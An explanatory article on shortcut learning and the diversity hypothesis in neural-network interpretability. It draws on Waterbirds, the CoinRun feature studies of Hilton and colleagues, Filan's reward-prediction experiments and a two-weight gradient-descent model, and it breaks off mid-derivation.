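# Shortcut features and training data: when narrow data leaves neurons hard to interpret

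## What are shortcut features, and what makes a neuron interpretable?

A shortcut feature is a property of the input that predicts the right answer in a neural network's training data but fails when conditions change. For example, a classifier that recognizes cows by the grass around them does well on photographs of pastures but badly on a photograph of a cow on a beach. Shortcuts also matter to people who study the inside of networks, because they can only find what the network learned in training. *Understanding RL Vision* (2020) proposed the diversity hypothesis, a conjecture that interpretable features tend to arise if and only if the training data is diverse enough.

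There are three separate questions to ask about a network: whether it generalises, meaning it stays accurate on inputs that were not in its training data; whether it relies on the property its designers intended; and whether a person can tell what its parts respond to. Answering yes to one does not settle the others.

### Training, neurons and directions

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one as a classifier, engineers collect labeled examples, such as bird photographs marked "waterbird" or "landbird". The network computes a prediction for each example, and a loss function measures the error as a single number. A common choice is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave the correct label. This loss is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* falls. The training algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly in the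 direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The label gives the kind of bird but doesn't indicate which part of the picture to use.

A neuron is one small step in a neural network's computation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is called the neuron's activation. Some neurons in image networks have high activations on curves at a certain angle and low activations otherwise, so people call them curve detectors.

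A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, either in one neuron or as a direction across many. If a layer has 500 neurons, its activations on one image form a list of 500 numbers, which is a point in a 500-dimensional space. A direction in that space corresponds to a fixed weighted sum of the activations, such as 0.6 times the first neuron's plus 0.8 times the second's, and the value of that sum is the strength of the feature. A single neuron is the special case where only one weight is nonzero. The best-known example of a direction comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result near the list for "queen". Gender is represented there by a direction across several numbers in the list, not by any single one.

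*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes two opposing pressures that affect whether a feature lines up with a single neuron. A nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately encourages features to line up with individual neurons. Where no such function acts, as in word embeddings, there is no reason to expect a feature to lie along one axis rather than at an angle between several. Having more features to store than neurons pushes the other way, discouraging features from lining up with single neurons.

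Treating features as directions is itself an approximation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes many successes for this idea, but also a growing list of representations that do not fit it.

Researchers also differ on what "feature" means. Barez and colleagues tie the word to concepts that humans can interpret. Elhage and colleagues were wary of that definition because a network that predicts how proteins fold might find an important chemical structure that nobody yet understands. The wider usage, which includes features that humans can't interpret, suits this subject better because it leaves open whether a given feature is interpretable. A feature is then interpretable if a person can describe its activations in words that correctly predict when it will be active on new inputs.

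### Waterbirds

The standard test case for shortcuts is an artificial dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl "waterbird" and all other species "landbird". In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds appear in front of a forest. The intended feature, the property the designers want the network to use, is the bird itself, with its shape, bill and plumage. The background is the shortcut, which many papers call a spurious feature.

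*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups cases like this under the term "shortcut learning". It defines a shortcut as a rule that works on test data from the training distribution, meaning the same range of inputs with the same frequencies, but fails on out-of-distribution data, where the range or frequencies differ. A rule that uses the intended feature works on both. Engineers usually test a network on a random sample held back from their original data, so the usual test doesn't reveal a shortcut. In one of the paper's demonstrations, a small network learned to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. It did very well on new pictures of the same sort, but when the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy dropped to that of random guessing because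 it had learned location instead of shape.

Geirhos and colleagues also point out that shape is the "intended" way to tell their stars from their moons only because people expect it to be, since location and the number of white pixels separated them too. Models also learn shortcuts from less tidy data. A classifier that found pneumonia in chest X-rays did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals, because it had learned to identify the hospital (by a metal token visible on the scan, for example) and to use how common pneumonia was there in its predictions.

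### When data tests a feature

Training alone does not rule out the shortcut. Suppose that in 1,000 training images, every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land. A rule based only on the background and a rule based only on the bird would both classify all 1,000 images correctly. At equal confidence, they would also have the same loss on every image, so no difference in loss would push the weights from one rule towards the other.

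Conflict examples are images on which the shortcut and the intended feature point to different labels, such as a duck in a bamboo forest. If we replace 50 of the 1,000 images with conflict examples, the bird rule still scores 100%, but the background rule scores 95%. If the background rule gives its answer with the same probability *p* every time, its average loss is −0.95 log *p* − 0.05 log(1 − *p*), which has a minimum of about 0.20 at *p* = 0.95 (with natural logarithms). The bird rule's loss can get arbitrarily close to zero.

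Training data *tests* a feature against a rival when it contains examples on which rules built on the two give different answers. Those 50 images test the background against the bird, but if every waterbird in the set also has webbed feet in view, they don't test feet against bills.

The real dataset is close to the second case. *Just Train Twice* (2021) calls the two groups of conflict examples "minority groups" and the other two "majority groups", and *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives their sizes.

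| Bird and background | Training images | Test images | Background rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | right |

In total, 240 of the 4,795 training images (5%) are conflict examples. A rule that used only the background would classify 95% of the training images correctly, but only 50% of the test images, where each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

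The conflict examples in the training data contradict the background rule, but Sagawa and colleagues found that their network still relied on the background at least in part. With standard training, it classified every training image correctly, including the conflict examples. On test images it scored 97.3% on average, with the groups weighted by their share of the training data, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four groups. A pure background rule would have scored 0% on that group if it was one of the conflict groups, so the network had evidently learned something about birds as well. Memorisation is the likeliest explanation for the gap between 60% and the network's perfect training accuracy, since a network can fit the training data by using the background for most images and memorising the exceptions. When the researchers added a penalty on large weights strong enough to prevent a perfect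 fit, accuracy on the worst group fell to 35.7% even on the training images, and to 21.3% on the test images, while the test average was still 95.7%.

Part of the shortfall may come from wrong labels. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) repeats an earlier finding that three of the species labelled "waterbird" are landbirds.

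Diversity describes a particular aspect of the data, such as an image's background. It depends on how widely that aspect varies and how independently of other aspects. The backgrounds in Waterbirds vary a fair amount, with oceans, lakes and two kinds of forest, but they hardly vary independently of the bird. Adding ten thousand photos of ducks on other lakes would widen the range of backgrounds, but the background would be just as good a shortcut as before. Geirhos and colleagues make the general point that shortcut opportunities do not disappear when a dataset merely grows.

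Two more terms describe what makes a network likely to use a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data. Here it is 95% for the background and 100% for the type of bird. Availability is how easily the network can extract the feature from the input. A large patch of blue is easier to extract than the shape of a bill. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats the two as separate quantities and connects availability with simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to learn simple functions of the input rather than complex ones.

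### Three reasons a neuron can be hard to read

If a researcher looks at the inputs that activate a neuron and cannot describe what they have in common, there are at least three possible explanations.

The neuron may help store several features at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated things: city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all five features were often active, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged them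 as a pentagon.

The pentagon's five feature directions are spaced 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, its two neighbours appear to be active at 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) and the other two at −0.81. A ReLU removes the negative readings and a small threshold removes the 0.31, leaving only the active feature. But if two features that are not neighbours are active together, each has a reading of only 0.19, while the absent feature between them has a reading of 0.62. The scheme therefore works only when features are rare enough that they seldom occur together. Each of the two dimensions is also hard to interpret on its own. If one corner of the pentagon lies on the first axis, the reading on that axis goes up for three of the five features and down for the other two.

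Researchers don't yet know whether superposition explains most polysemantic neurons in large language models. Barez and colleagues call this explanation a hypothesis and cite Lecomte and colleagues, who found polysemantic neurons in networks with enough neurons for every feature.

Another possibility is that the neuron helps to store particular training examples. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of toy network on small datasets, with 10,000 possible features and again only two dimensions. The features formed a messy scatter when plotted, while the training examples formed a regular polygon with one example at each corner. The network had assigned its directions to individual examples. A person who searches such a network for general properties will not find a good description, because the accurate description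 is a list of examples. This explanation overlaps with the previous one, since the memorised examples were also in superposition.

The neuron may also respond to one consistent thing that people have no word for. Geirhos and colleagues mention image classifiers that use high-frequency patterns almost invisible to the human eye, and others whose decisions depend on a single pixel. Barez and colleagues allow for such concepts in their definitions, under which a unit of information can be coherent and reusable inside a network without having a natural human description. They add that researchers have explored these concepts very little.

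More varied training data could plausibly remove the advantage of memorising, or break the link between an odd pixel pattern and the label. It is much less obvious that more variety would reduce superposition, because broader data may give a network more features to store, each of them rarer, and in the toy model superposition appears under those conditions.

### Readable shortcuts

Shortcut features can still be easy to interpret. If a neuron responds to water, the description "active when there is water in the picture" would predict its activations on new images very well, yet in Waterbirds that neuron would also be a shortcut. In *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show a case from ordinary photographs. They used class activation maps, which highlight the regions of an image that contribute most to a prediction, on a network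 that had seen many pictures of some classes and few of others. For a tench, a fish from a well-stocked class, the map highlighted the fish. For a speedboat, from a class with few examples, it shifted to the sea behind the boat, a shortcut that is easy to recognize from the map.

Neurons can also be uninterpretable when the network isn't using a shortcut. A network could classify birds by their shape, as its designers hoped, but spread the shape over hundreds of polysemantic neurons that make no sense individually. Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on how it relates to the task, which is a separate question from whether a person can understand it. Narrow data may well produce both shortcuts and uninterpretable neurons, but each effect needs its own evidence.

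### How researchers judge whether a feature is readable

The most common way to interpret a neuron or direction is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they share. *Understanding RL Vision* did this for a network that plays a simple video game, sampling a few thousand game screens and showing the patches with the strongest activations. The resulting labels range from definite ones, such as "Coin", to tentative ones, such as "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform" and one that ends in a question mark.

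Human ratings can quantify such impressions. For the same article, two researchers independently scored each network's features on whether they focused consistently on the same objects and whether their influence on the network's estimate of success made sense. The article calls this process subjective and noisy. For one network, for example, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%.

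Large networks have far too many features for people to inspect by hand, so researchers also use automated descriptions, in which a program gathers the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and infers what the feature captures.

Researchers often use two tools to find directions to interpret. A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations to test whether they carry some information, such as the type of background. It can show that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits activations into many directions, with only a few active at once, in the hope that each can be interpreted. It approximates the list of activations *h* as *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the directions and *z* holds their strengths. Training minimises the squared error of that approximation plus a penalty on the total size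 of *z*, which pushes most of the strengths to zero. Barez and colleagues warn that the directions can duplicate or absorb one another if the settings are wrong.

A good description of a neuron must hold for inputs that weren't used to write it. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the neuron's activation affect the network's output as the description predicts. For example, a neuron for the word "blue" should have high activation on "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and raising or lowering that activation by hand should move the output towards or away from blue things.

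## Where does the idea that varied data makes features interpretable come from?

The diversity hypothesis comes from *Understanding RL Vision*, in which Hilton, Cammarata, Carter, Goh and Olah studied a network that plays the video game CoinRun. They could interpret the features in one of its layers only when the network had trained on many different levels, and they proposed the hypothesis to explain this. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, later applied other methods to networks trained on the same game and found much less that a person could interpret.

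### CoinRun's random levels

CoinRun is a simple platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to measure how well game-playing programs perform on levels they were not trained on. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past moving enemies, buzzsaws and lava pits to reach a single coin at the far right. A level ends when the character hits a hazard or collects the coin, or after 1,000 steps.

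The program that controls the character, called an agent, learns through reinforcement learning. It tries actions, and the training algorithm makes the ones that led to more reward more likely in future. In CoinRun, the only reward comes from collecting the coin, and the agent gets no labels identifying objects such as buzzsaws.

A computer program builds the levels from random choices, a technique called procedural generation. It picks a difficulty from 1 to 3 for each level, which affects the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. One starting number, the seed, determines all these choices, so the same seed always produces the same level. With 2³² possible seeds, about four billion, researchers can give an agent practically unlimited levels, or they can restrict it to 100 levels by allowing only 100 seeds.

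An agent trained on a small number of levels can do well by memorising them. One network that Cobbe and colleagues trained on 100 levels completed 99% of those levels but only 67% of new ones. When they trained the same design on 16,000 levels, it completed about 98% of both. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, found the same pattern across the 16 games of Procgen Benchmark, where agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to do equally well on old and new ones. They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order. Those agents became competent at the first several levels, but tests on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

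Procedural generation varies only some aspects of a game. In CoinRun, it varies the layout of the level, but the objects come from a small set of pictures, the rules never change, and the coin is always at the far right.

### How the researchers found features

Hilton and colleagues gave their network one 64-by-64-pixel colour image at a time, centred on the character. The shades of two small grey squares in the top left corner showed the character's speed. The image passed through five convolutional layers and then three ordinary ones. A convolutional layer applies the same set of small detectors at every position in the image. The outputs of one detector at all positions form a channel. The third convolutional layer, which matters most here, had 32 channels.

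The network produced a policy, which gave a probability for each of the nine possible actions, and a value function, which estimated future reward, discounted by 0.1% for every step of delay. Since the coin is the only reward, the value function is roughly the agent's chance of finishing the level. A coin that the agent is certain to reach in 100 steps counts as 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90. After around two billion steps of training, the agent failed about one level in 200.

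To find out which activations mattered, the researchers used a method called integrated gradients. Let *a* be the list of activations in the third layer and *F*(*a*) the value that the rest of the network computes from them. The method scales all the activations up together from zero to their actual size. Along the way it measures how sensitive *F* is to each one, and then it multiplies the average sensitivity by the activation:

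attribution of activation *i* = *aᵢ* × ∫₀¹ (∂*F*/∂*aᵢ*)(α*a*) dα

The attributions add up to *F*(*a*) − *F*(0), so they divide the agent's estimate among the channels and positions that produced it. Positive attributions come from things that raise the estimate, such as coins, and negative ones come from things that lower it, such as enemies.

The researchers next reduced the 32 channels to a handful of features. They sampled a few thousand game screens and made a large table of attributions, with a row for each position on each screen and a column for each channel. Attributions can be negative, so they separated the positive and negative parts. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table as the product of two much smaller tables with no negative numbers. Each row of one small table is a direction, a weighted combination of channels that tend to matter together.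 Most of the directions were close to a single channel.

The interface displayed eight such features. The researchers labelled them by looking at the image patches where each was strongest, and found features for coins, buzzsaws, enemies moving left and other objects. The labels also helped explain mistakes. The value function once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network had mistaken a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, for a coin.

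### Testing the labels by editing the network

If a direction *v* represents buzzsaws, removing it should make the agent run into buzzsaws without affecting anything else. Hilton and colleagues changed the weights of the next layer so that it received *a* − (*a*·*v* / *v*·*v*)*v* instead of the activations *a*. This subtracts the part of *a* that lies along *v*. They did this for buzzsaws in one copy of the network and for left-moving enemies in another, and tested each copy on 10,000 levels. The table shows the share of levels that the agent failed, by cause.

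| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Failures due to buzzsaws rose about 34-fold in the first edited network, while other failures stayed about the same. The second edit also raised failures from enemies moving right, probably because enemies can turn around. These results are good evidence that the labels describe something the network uses, stronger than a collection of suggestive image patches.

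The network could also detect buzzsaws without the buzzsaw feature. When the researchers left the network unedited but made the buzzsaws invisible, it failed 32.20% of levels because of them. The edit therefore added about 39% as many failures as making the buzzsaws invisible did. The features in the interface did not include whatever else the network used to detect buzzsaws.

### The hypothesis

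All of these results came from the third convolutional layer. The researchers found features in the other layers much harder to interpret, and when they trained on few game levels, they could hardly find any interpretable features. They noticed that the third layer works with objects and their locations, which CoinRun also randomises. They proposed that features at a given level of abstraction tend to be interpretable "if and only if the training distribution is diverse enough" at that level.

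A level of abstraction here is roughly how far a description is from raw pixels. Colours and edges are low-level, objects are middle-level, and situations such as "an enemy is about to land where I am going to jump" are high-level. CoinRun has only a handful of visual patterns, and the network's early layers seemed to consist mostly of memorised colour combinations that pick them out. Its rules are few and simple, and the later layers seemed to contain mixtures of object combinations that the researchers could not decipher. The features were easy to interpret only at the middle level, which was also the only level with much variety.

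The two halves of "if and only if" rest on different arguments. "Only if" means that features will not be interpretable without diverse training data. Hilton and colleagues expected people to understand a feature only if it is general, meaning that it responds to the same kind of thing in many situations. When the data is narrow, training does not favour general features, because memorised details earn just as much reward.

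They were less confident in the other half, that diversity leads to interpretable features. Diversity cannot guarantee an interpretable feature for something irrelevant to the task. If the backgrounds vary enormously but have no effect on the reward, representing them well does not improve the network's performance. They claimed that diversity is usually enough in practice, because a lack of it is usually what stops networks from generalising.

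Both halves are weakest in the step from general to interpretable, because a feature can work on every new level without matching anything people have a word for. The hypothesis also leaves out the design of the network, which can make features easier or harder to interpret even when the varied levels are the same. Hilton and colleagues used five convolutional layers instead of the 12 in the design they started from. They thought this choice helped more than any other, because it concentrated the object features in one layer instead of spreading them over several, where they mixed with less interpretable ones.

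### Training on fewer levels

To test the hypothesis, the researchers trained agents on fixed sets of levels. The agent trained on only 100 levels was much harder to interpret. Its value function rose smoothly through each level, which suggests that it had memorised how many steps remained until the end. Its features focused on irrelevant objects in the background.

They then repeated the training with seven different numbers of levels, from 100 to 100,000, and trained two networks for each. Two researchers rated the eight features of every network for consistent focus and for a sensible effect on the value function. All the published scores are multiples of 1.25%, as they would be if each of the eight features were marked out of ten. In the table below, success rates are averaged over two networks and interpretability scores over four ratings.

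| Training levels | Success on unseen levels | Features interpretable (mean) | Lowest and highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4% to 53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6% to 23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10% to 21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24% to 45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54% to 90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75% to 90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70% to 96% |

Every network completed more than 99% of the levels it had trained on, so the difference doesn't show up in training performance. The overall trend is strong, since even the highest rating for 300 or 1,000 levels is far below the lowest rating for 10,000. The apparent dip after 100 levels is probably noise, because it comes from a single rating of 52.5%, and the other three ratings at that step average 9%.

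Generalisation and interpretability improved at different rates. Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, success on new levels rose by 11 percentage points, but interpretability did not improve. Between 3,000 and 30,000, success rose by nine points, while the share of interpretable features more than doubled. An agent can therefore complete nine out of ten new levels even when most of its features are hard to interpret.

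Hilton and colleagues listed several flaws in the experiment. The raters did not know how many levels each network had trained on, but they could sometimes guess, because a smooth value function suggests memorisation. Rating was also tedious, so the raters stopped once they thought the trend was clear, which introduced some selection bias. Hilton and colleagues described the results as mainly illustrative and the hypothesis as "highly unproven".

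Another problem with the scores is that they combine whether people can understand a feature with whether the network relies on sensible things. A feature lost marks if it made the value function depend on background objects, which should be irrelevant. But a feature that always responds to the same background tree would be easy to describe, even though it is a poor guide to the level's outcome. Networks that memorise their levels would lose marks for relying on irrelevant objects even if their features were clear, so part of the trend may reflect fewer shortcuts rather than greater clarity.

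### Why images generated from noise did not help

The researchers also tried gradient-based feature visualisation, a popular technique that starts with random noise instead of a game screen and repeatedly adjusts every pixel to increase a chosen neuron's activation. For a network trained on a large collection of photographs, the result often shows what the neuron detects. For the CoinRun network, it produced shapeless clouds of colour in every layer except the first.

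They tried to fix this by shifting the image slightly between steps, by penalising extreme colours and by maximising combinations of channels instead of single ones. None of these made a noticeable difference.

Their explanation is that CoinRun requires very little visual ability. Suppose that every buzzsaw in the game contains a certain grey pixel beside a certain white one, and nothing else does. A detector for that pair would find every buzzsaw. But an image is a list of 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers, and an enormous number of meaningless images contain the same pair. A search that starts from noise will reach one of those long before it reaches a buzzsaw. The detector therefore works well on the narrow range of images the game produces but behaves unpredictably on other images.

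To see whether more visual variety would help, Hilton and colleagues retrained the network on a version of the game with procedurally generated pictures for the objects. They also added random noise to the images and briefly tried training on images designed to fool the network. None of these changes improved the visualisations. They suggested that small configurations of pixels were still enough to solve the modified game. The new images were more varied, but they did not include cases where the pixel shortcuts would fail and recognising the objects would work.

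The paper draws two lessons for the hypothesis. First, a lack of low-level diversity seems to make features at every level harder to visualise, possibly because the visualisation method works backwards through the early layers. Second, diversity may have to be judged against what the task requires, since variation that the network can safely ignore does not improve its features.

The researchers could therefore interpret the same layer using game screens but not using images they generated from noise. Descriptions like "coin" predicted activations on game screens, but the experiments didn't show that they would hold on other kinds of image.

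### Networks that predict the reward

Filan ran into the same difficulty when he trained networks to predict the reward in CoinRun, rather than training an agent. Each network received two consecutive screens and estimated the reward for each possible action. The correct answer was 10 if the character reached the coin and 0 otherwise. The networks had five wide convolutional layers, and Filan made them larger than necessary so that they could represent whatever was relevant.

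The data came from about 9,900 games played by a trained agent, with roughly 900,000 pairs of screens for training and 100,000 for testing. Only 0.93% of the pairs had a reward. The loss was the average squared error, so a network that always guessed the mean would have a loss of about 0.92 (100 × 0.0093 × 0.9907). Filan's two main networks, trained for 15 and 40 passes through the data, had test losses of 0.046 and 0.038, so by the usual standard they had learned the task.

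Feature visualisation suggested otherwise. Filan generated pairs of images that maximised the first network's predicted reward. The predictions were between 200 and 1,200, although the highest reward in the game is 10. The images showed high-contrast shapes that stayed in the same place but changed from pink to cyan between the two screens. To test whether the colours alone explained the predictions, he showed the network a plain pink screen followed by a plain cyan one, and it did not predict a high reward.

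Filan also started from real screens showing the character reaching the coin and adjusted them to increase the network's prediction. A fuzzy patch grew around the character and the coin until it covered nearly the whole image. The patch still formed around them when he moved both to one side, so the network was responding to that pair of objects and not just to the centre of the screen. Beyond this, he could not work out what the network was computing.

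Because the optimised images looked like noise, he tried actual noise, with every pixel drawn at random. He also edited 16 real pairs of screens by hand. In one version he moved the character and the coin to the left, and in another he placed the coin above the character, which jumped to reach it. The correct reward in both cases was still 10. The table gives the average predictions, along with those of a third network described below.

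| Input | 15 passes | 40 passes | Trained on fooling images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real screens, coin reached | 9.7 | 9.7 | 8.9 |
| Character and coin moved left | 6.0 | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| Coin above the character | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Two different noise images | 7.3 | 40.1 | about 0 |
| The same noise image twice | 9.9 | 70.5 | about 0 |

Both main networks predicted almost no reward for reaching a coin from below, and a large reward for noise. Longer training lowered the test loss but made the predictions for noise much worse, so the test loss did not reveal the problem. A network that Filan trained on another Procgen game, Heist, also predicted high rewards for noise when the two images differed.

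Filan then trained probes to test whether the networks represented the distance between the character and the coin. On screens where the coin was visible, always guessing the average distance gave a squared error of 1.83. The best probe on the first network, at the third of its five layers, reduced this to 0.86, while probes on an untrained network did no better than guessing the average. So the first network had some information about distance, but it wasn't very precise. At the last layer, the probe's error was 1.82.

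These probes averaged each channel over all positions in the image before making a prediction. A channel that marks the coin's exact location would lose that location in the average, so an early layer could contain good information about distance that the probe could not recover. The last layer also does not need the distance, as long as it registers whether the character has reached the coin. The failure when the coin was above the character is better evidence that the networks did not use the general idea of reaching the coin.

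Filan next tried to repair the networks by adversarial training. He generated images with high predicted rewards, added them to the training data with a target reward of 0, and continued training. Most attempts were unstable, but one reached a test loss of 0.109. That network no longer predicted rewards for noise, and some of the images that still produced false predictions contained yellow pixels near the coin's position and a smear that resembled the character. But its predictions were just as wrong for coins above the character, and its probe results were worse. Filan noted that its higher test loss may be partly responsible.

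His last experiment replaced the game with a simpler problem, so that he knew exactly which quantities a network should compute. Each image had two red, two blue and two green dots in random positions on a white square, and the network had to predict the average distance between dots of the same colour. His two networks had test losses of 0.0052 and 0.0055, compared with 0.0166 for guessing the average. A natural solution is to compute the distance for each colour and average the three, but the networks seemed to represent these distances only roughly. Probes for them improved towards the last layer, where their error was still about half that of guessing.

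### Does this refute the diversity hypothesis?

Filan argued that these results count against the assumption behind the usual tools, which is that networks represent understandable features as directions. He also argued that the field needs a new way of thinking. He quoted the claim by Cobbe and colleagues that the "intrinsic diversity" of Procgen games forces agents to learn robust policies. He accepted this claim about policies, but pointed out that the diversity had not produced reward predictions that hold up under large changes.

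The evidence is weaker as a test of the diversity hypothesis. Filan did not vary the number of levels, so his results cannot show whether more variety would have made the features clearer. He also relied on images generated from noise, a technique that had failed on Hilton and colleagues' most interpretable network. They had succeeded with attribution combined with patches from real screens, which was not among his main tools. Finally, he probed for only one quantity, distance, which he had chosen in advance. Even if a probe for distance fails, the network may have other features that people could describe.

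The kind of variety in Filan's data also matters. The levels had many layouts, but the coin was always in the same kind of place, so nearly all the rewarded examples would have shown the character reaching a coin on the ground near the right-hand end of the level. A network could predict those rewards from a particular arrangement of character, coin and floor, and no training example would contradict it. When Filan's edited screens changed that arrangement, the predictions collapsed. This fits a version of the hypothesis in which the data has to vary in the relevant aspect, here the coin's position relative to everything else.

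In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) found signs of the same gap in agents that run to the end of the level and ignore the coin when it is somewhere else. They applied Hilton and colleagues' tools to levels with randomly placed coins. One feature clearly picked out coins on ordinary levels. When the coins were placed randomly, several features had coins among their strongest examples, mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground, and none seemed to detect coins regardless of the surroundings. The coins also generally stopped contributing positively to the value function.

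Hilton replied with two concerns about the test. His network had trained on the original version of CoinRun, but the altered levels came from the slightly different Procgen version, which lacks the grey squares that show speed. The team had also used the altered levels both to choose the features and to measure their effects, so the original coin direction might still respond to coins but no longer rank among the most important directions. He suggested keeping the original directions and measuring their effects on the altered levels.

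*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) later avoided the question of which directions to choose by comparing its agent's value function on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The value was much higher near the end of a level, but the coin made no discernible difference. The paper concluded that random layouts were not enough and that "diversity of a different sort is needed".

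Hilton and colleagues had already described how this could happen. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every CoinRun level. If the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, a network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall. It could also add 3 points for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, with the same result on every training level. The label "coin" may therefore fit a feature very well on those levels but be little help in predicting how the network would treat a coin by itself.

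The results with dots are harder to explain by a lack of diversity. Filan placed the dots at random in every image and used up to nine million images, so the distances varied widely and the colours varied independently of position. If diversity alone were enough, those networks should have represented the three distances clearly. They may have failed to because they had not fully learned the task, as their errors show. Filan also mentions that convolutional networks are known to have trouble representing coordinates. The result supports Hilton and colleagues' own caveat that diversity does not guarantee interpretable features.

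If we can explain every failure afterwards by saying that the "relevant aspect" didn't vary, no experiment could count against the hypothesis. To test it, researchers need to state in advance which aspect has to vary and by how much. Hilton and colleagues left that question open, along with how to define a level of abstraction.

### Evidence from other agents

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with different numbers of levels, but a few studies of other agents are indirectly relevant. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) examined a network trained on procedurally generated mazes. They found fairly interpretable features for walls and paths, even though the agent relied partly on the shortcut of heading for the top right corner.

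*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) studies an agent that plays a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the network's 32 channels to look for interpretable features. Every interpretable feature they found was already present in a single channel, usually at least as cleanly. For features that represent the agent's actions, the single channels scored on average 5.9% higher than the autoencoder features on F1, which combines how often a detector is right when it fires with the share of real cases it catches. In Hilton and colleagues' agent, the interpretable directions were also close to single channels.

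Neither study compared narrow training data with varied data, so they cannot show that variety was the cause. The direct evidence still comes from Hilton and colleagues' 14 networks, all trained on one game and rated by two of the people who proposed the hypothesis. A stronger test would vary the level layout and the coin's position separately, and ask raters with no stake in the result to predict when each feature will be active on new screens.

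## Why do networks learn the easiest predictive signal first?

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would lower the loss. The weight on an input that strongly predicts the label therefore grows quickly, and once most predictions are correct, little error remains to train the other weights. A model with only two weights can show this, and why a few conflict examples take so long to have an effect.

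### A model with two inputs

Let the label *y* be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The easy input, *x*₁ = 3*y*, represents the background, and the hard input, *x*₂ = *y*, represents the bird. Either input alone determines the label, but the easy input is three times as large. The model computes a score, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and predicts the label with the same sign.

The margin *m* is *y* times the score. It is positive when the prediction is correct, and it grows with the model's confidence. The probability of the correct label is *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*m*), and the loss is −log *p*, also known as cross-entropy. With learning rate η, one step of gradient descent makes these changes:

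Δ*w*₁ = 3η(1 − *p*)

Δ*w*₂ = η(1 − *p*)

The factor 1 − *p* is the remaining error. It shrinks as the model becomes confident, but it scales both weights' updates equally, so the ratio of the updates never changes. If both weights start at zero, *w*₁ is therefore always three times *w*₂. The easy input then contributes 3*w*₁ = 9*w*₂ to the margin and the hard input contributes *w*₂, so the easy input supplies nine tenths of the margin.

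On a conflict example, *x*₁ = −3*y* and *x*₂ = *y*. The margin is −3*w*₁ + *w*₂ = −8*w*₂, which is negative, so the model gets every conflict example wrong. Further training makes it more confident in these mistakes.

The easy input also limits how much the model learns from the hard one. The model is 95% confident when the margin reaches 2.94, and at that point *w*₂ is only 0.29. Without the easy input, *w*₂ would have to reach 2.94 to give the same confidence.

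### What 5% conflict examples change

Now suppose that 5% of the training examples are conflict examples. Let *p*ₘ be the probability of the correct label on the majority, where the inputs agree, and *p*꜀ the same probability on conflict examples. The changes become:

Δ*w*₁ = 3η[0.95(1 − *p*ₘ) − 0.05(1 − *p*꜀)]

Δ*w*₂ = η[0.95(1 − *p*ₘ) + 0.05(1 − *p*꜀)]

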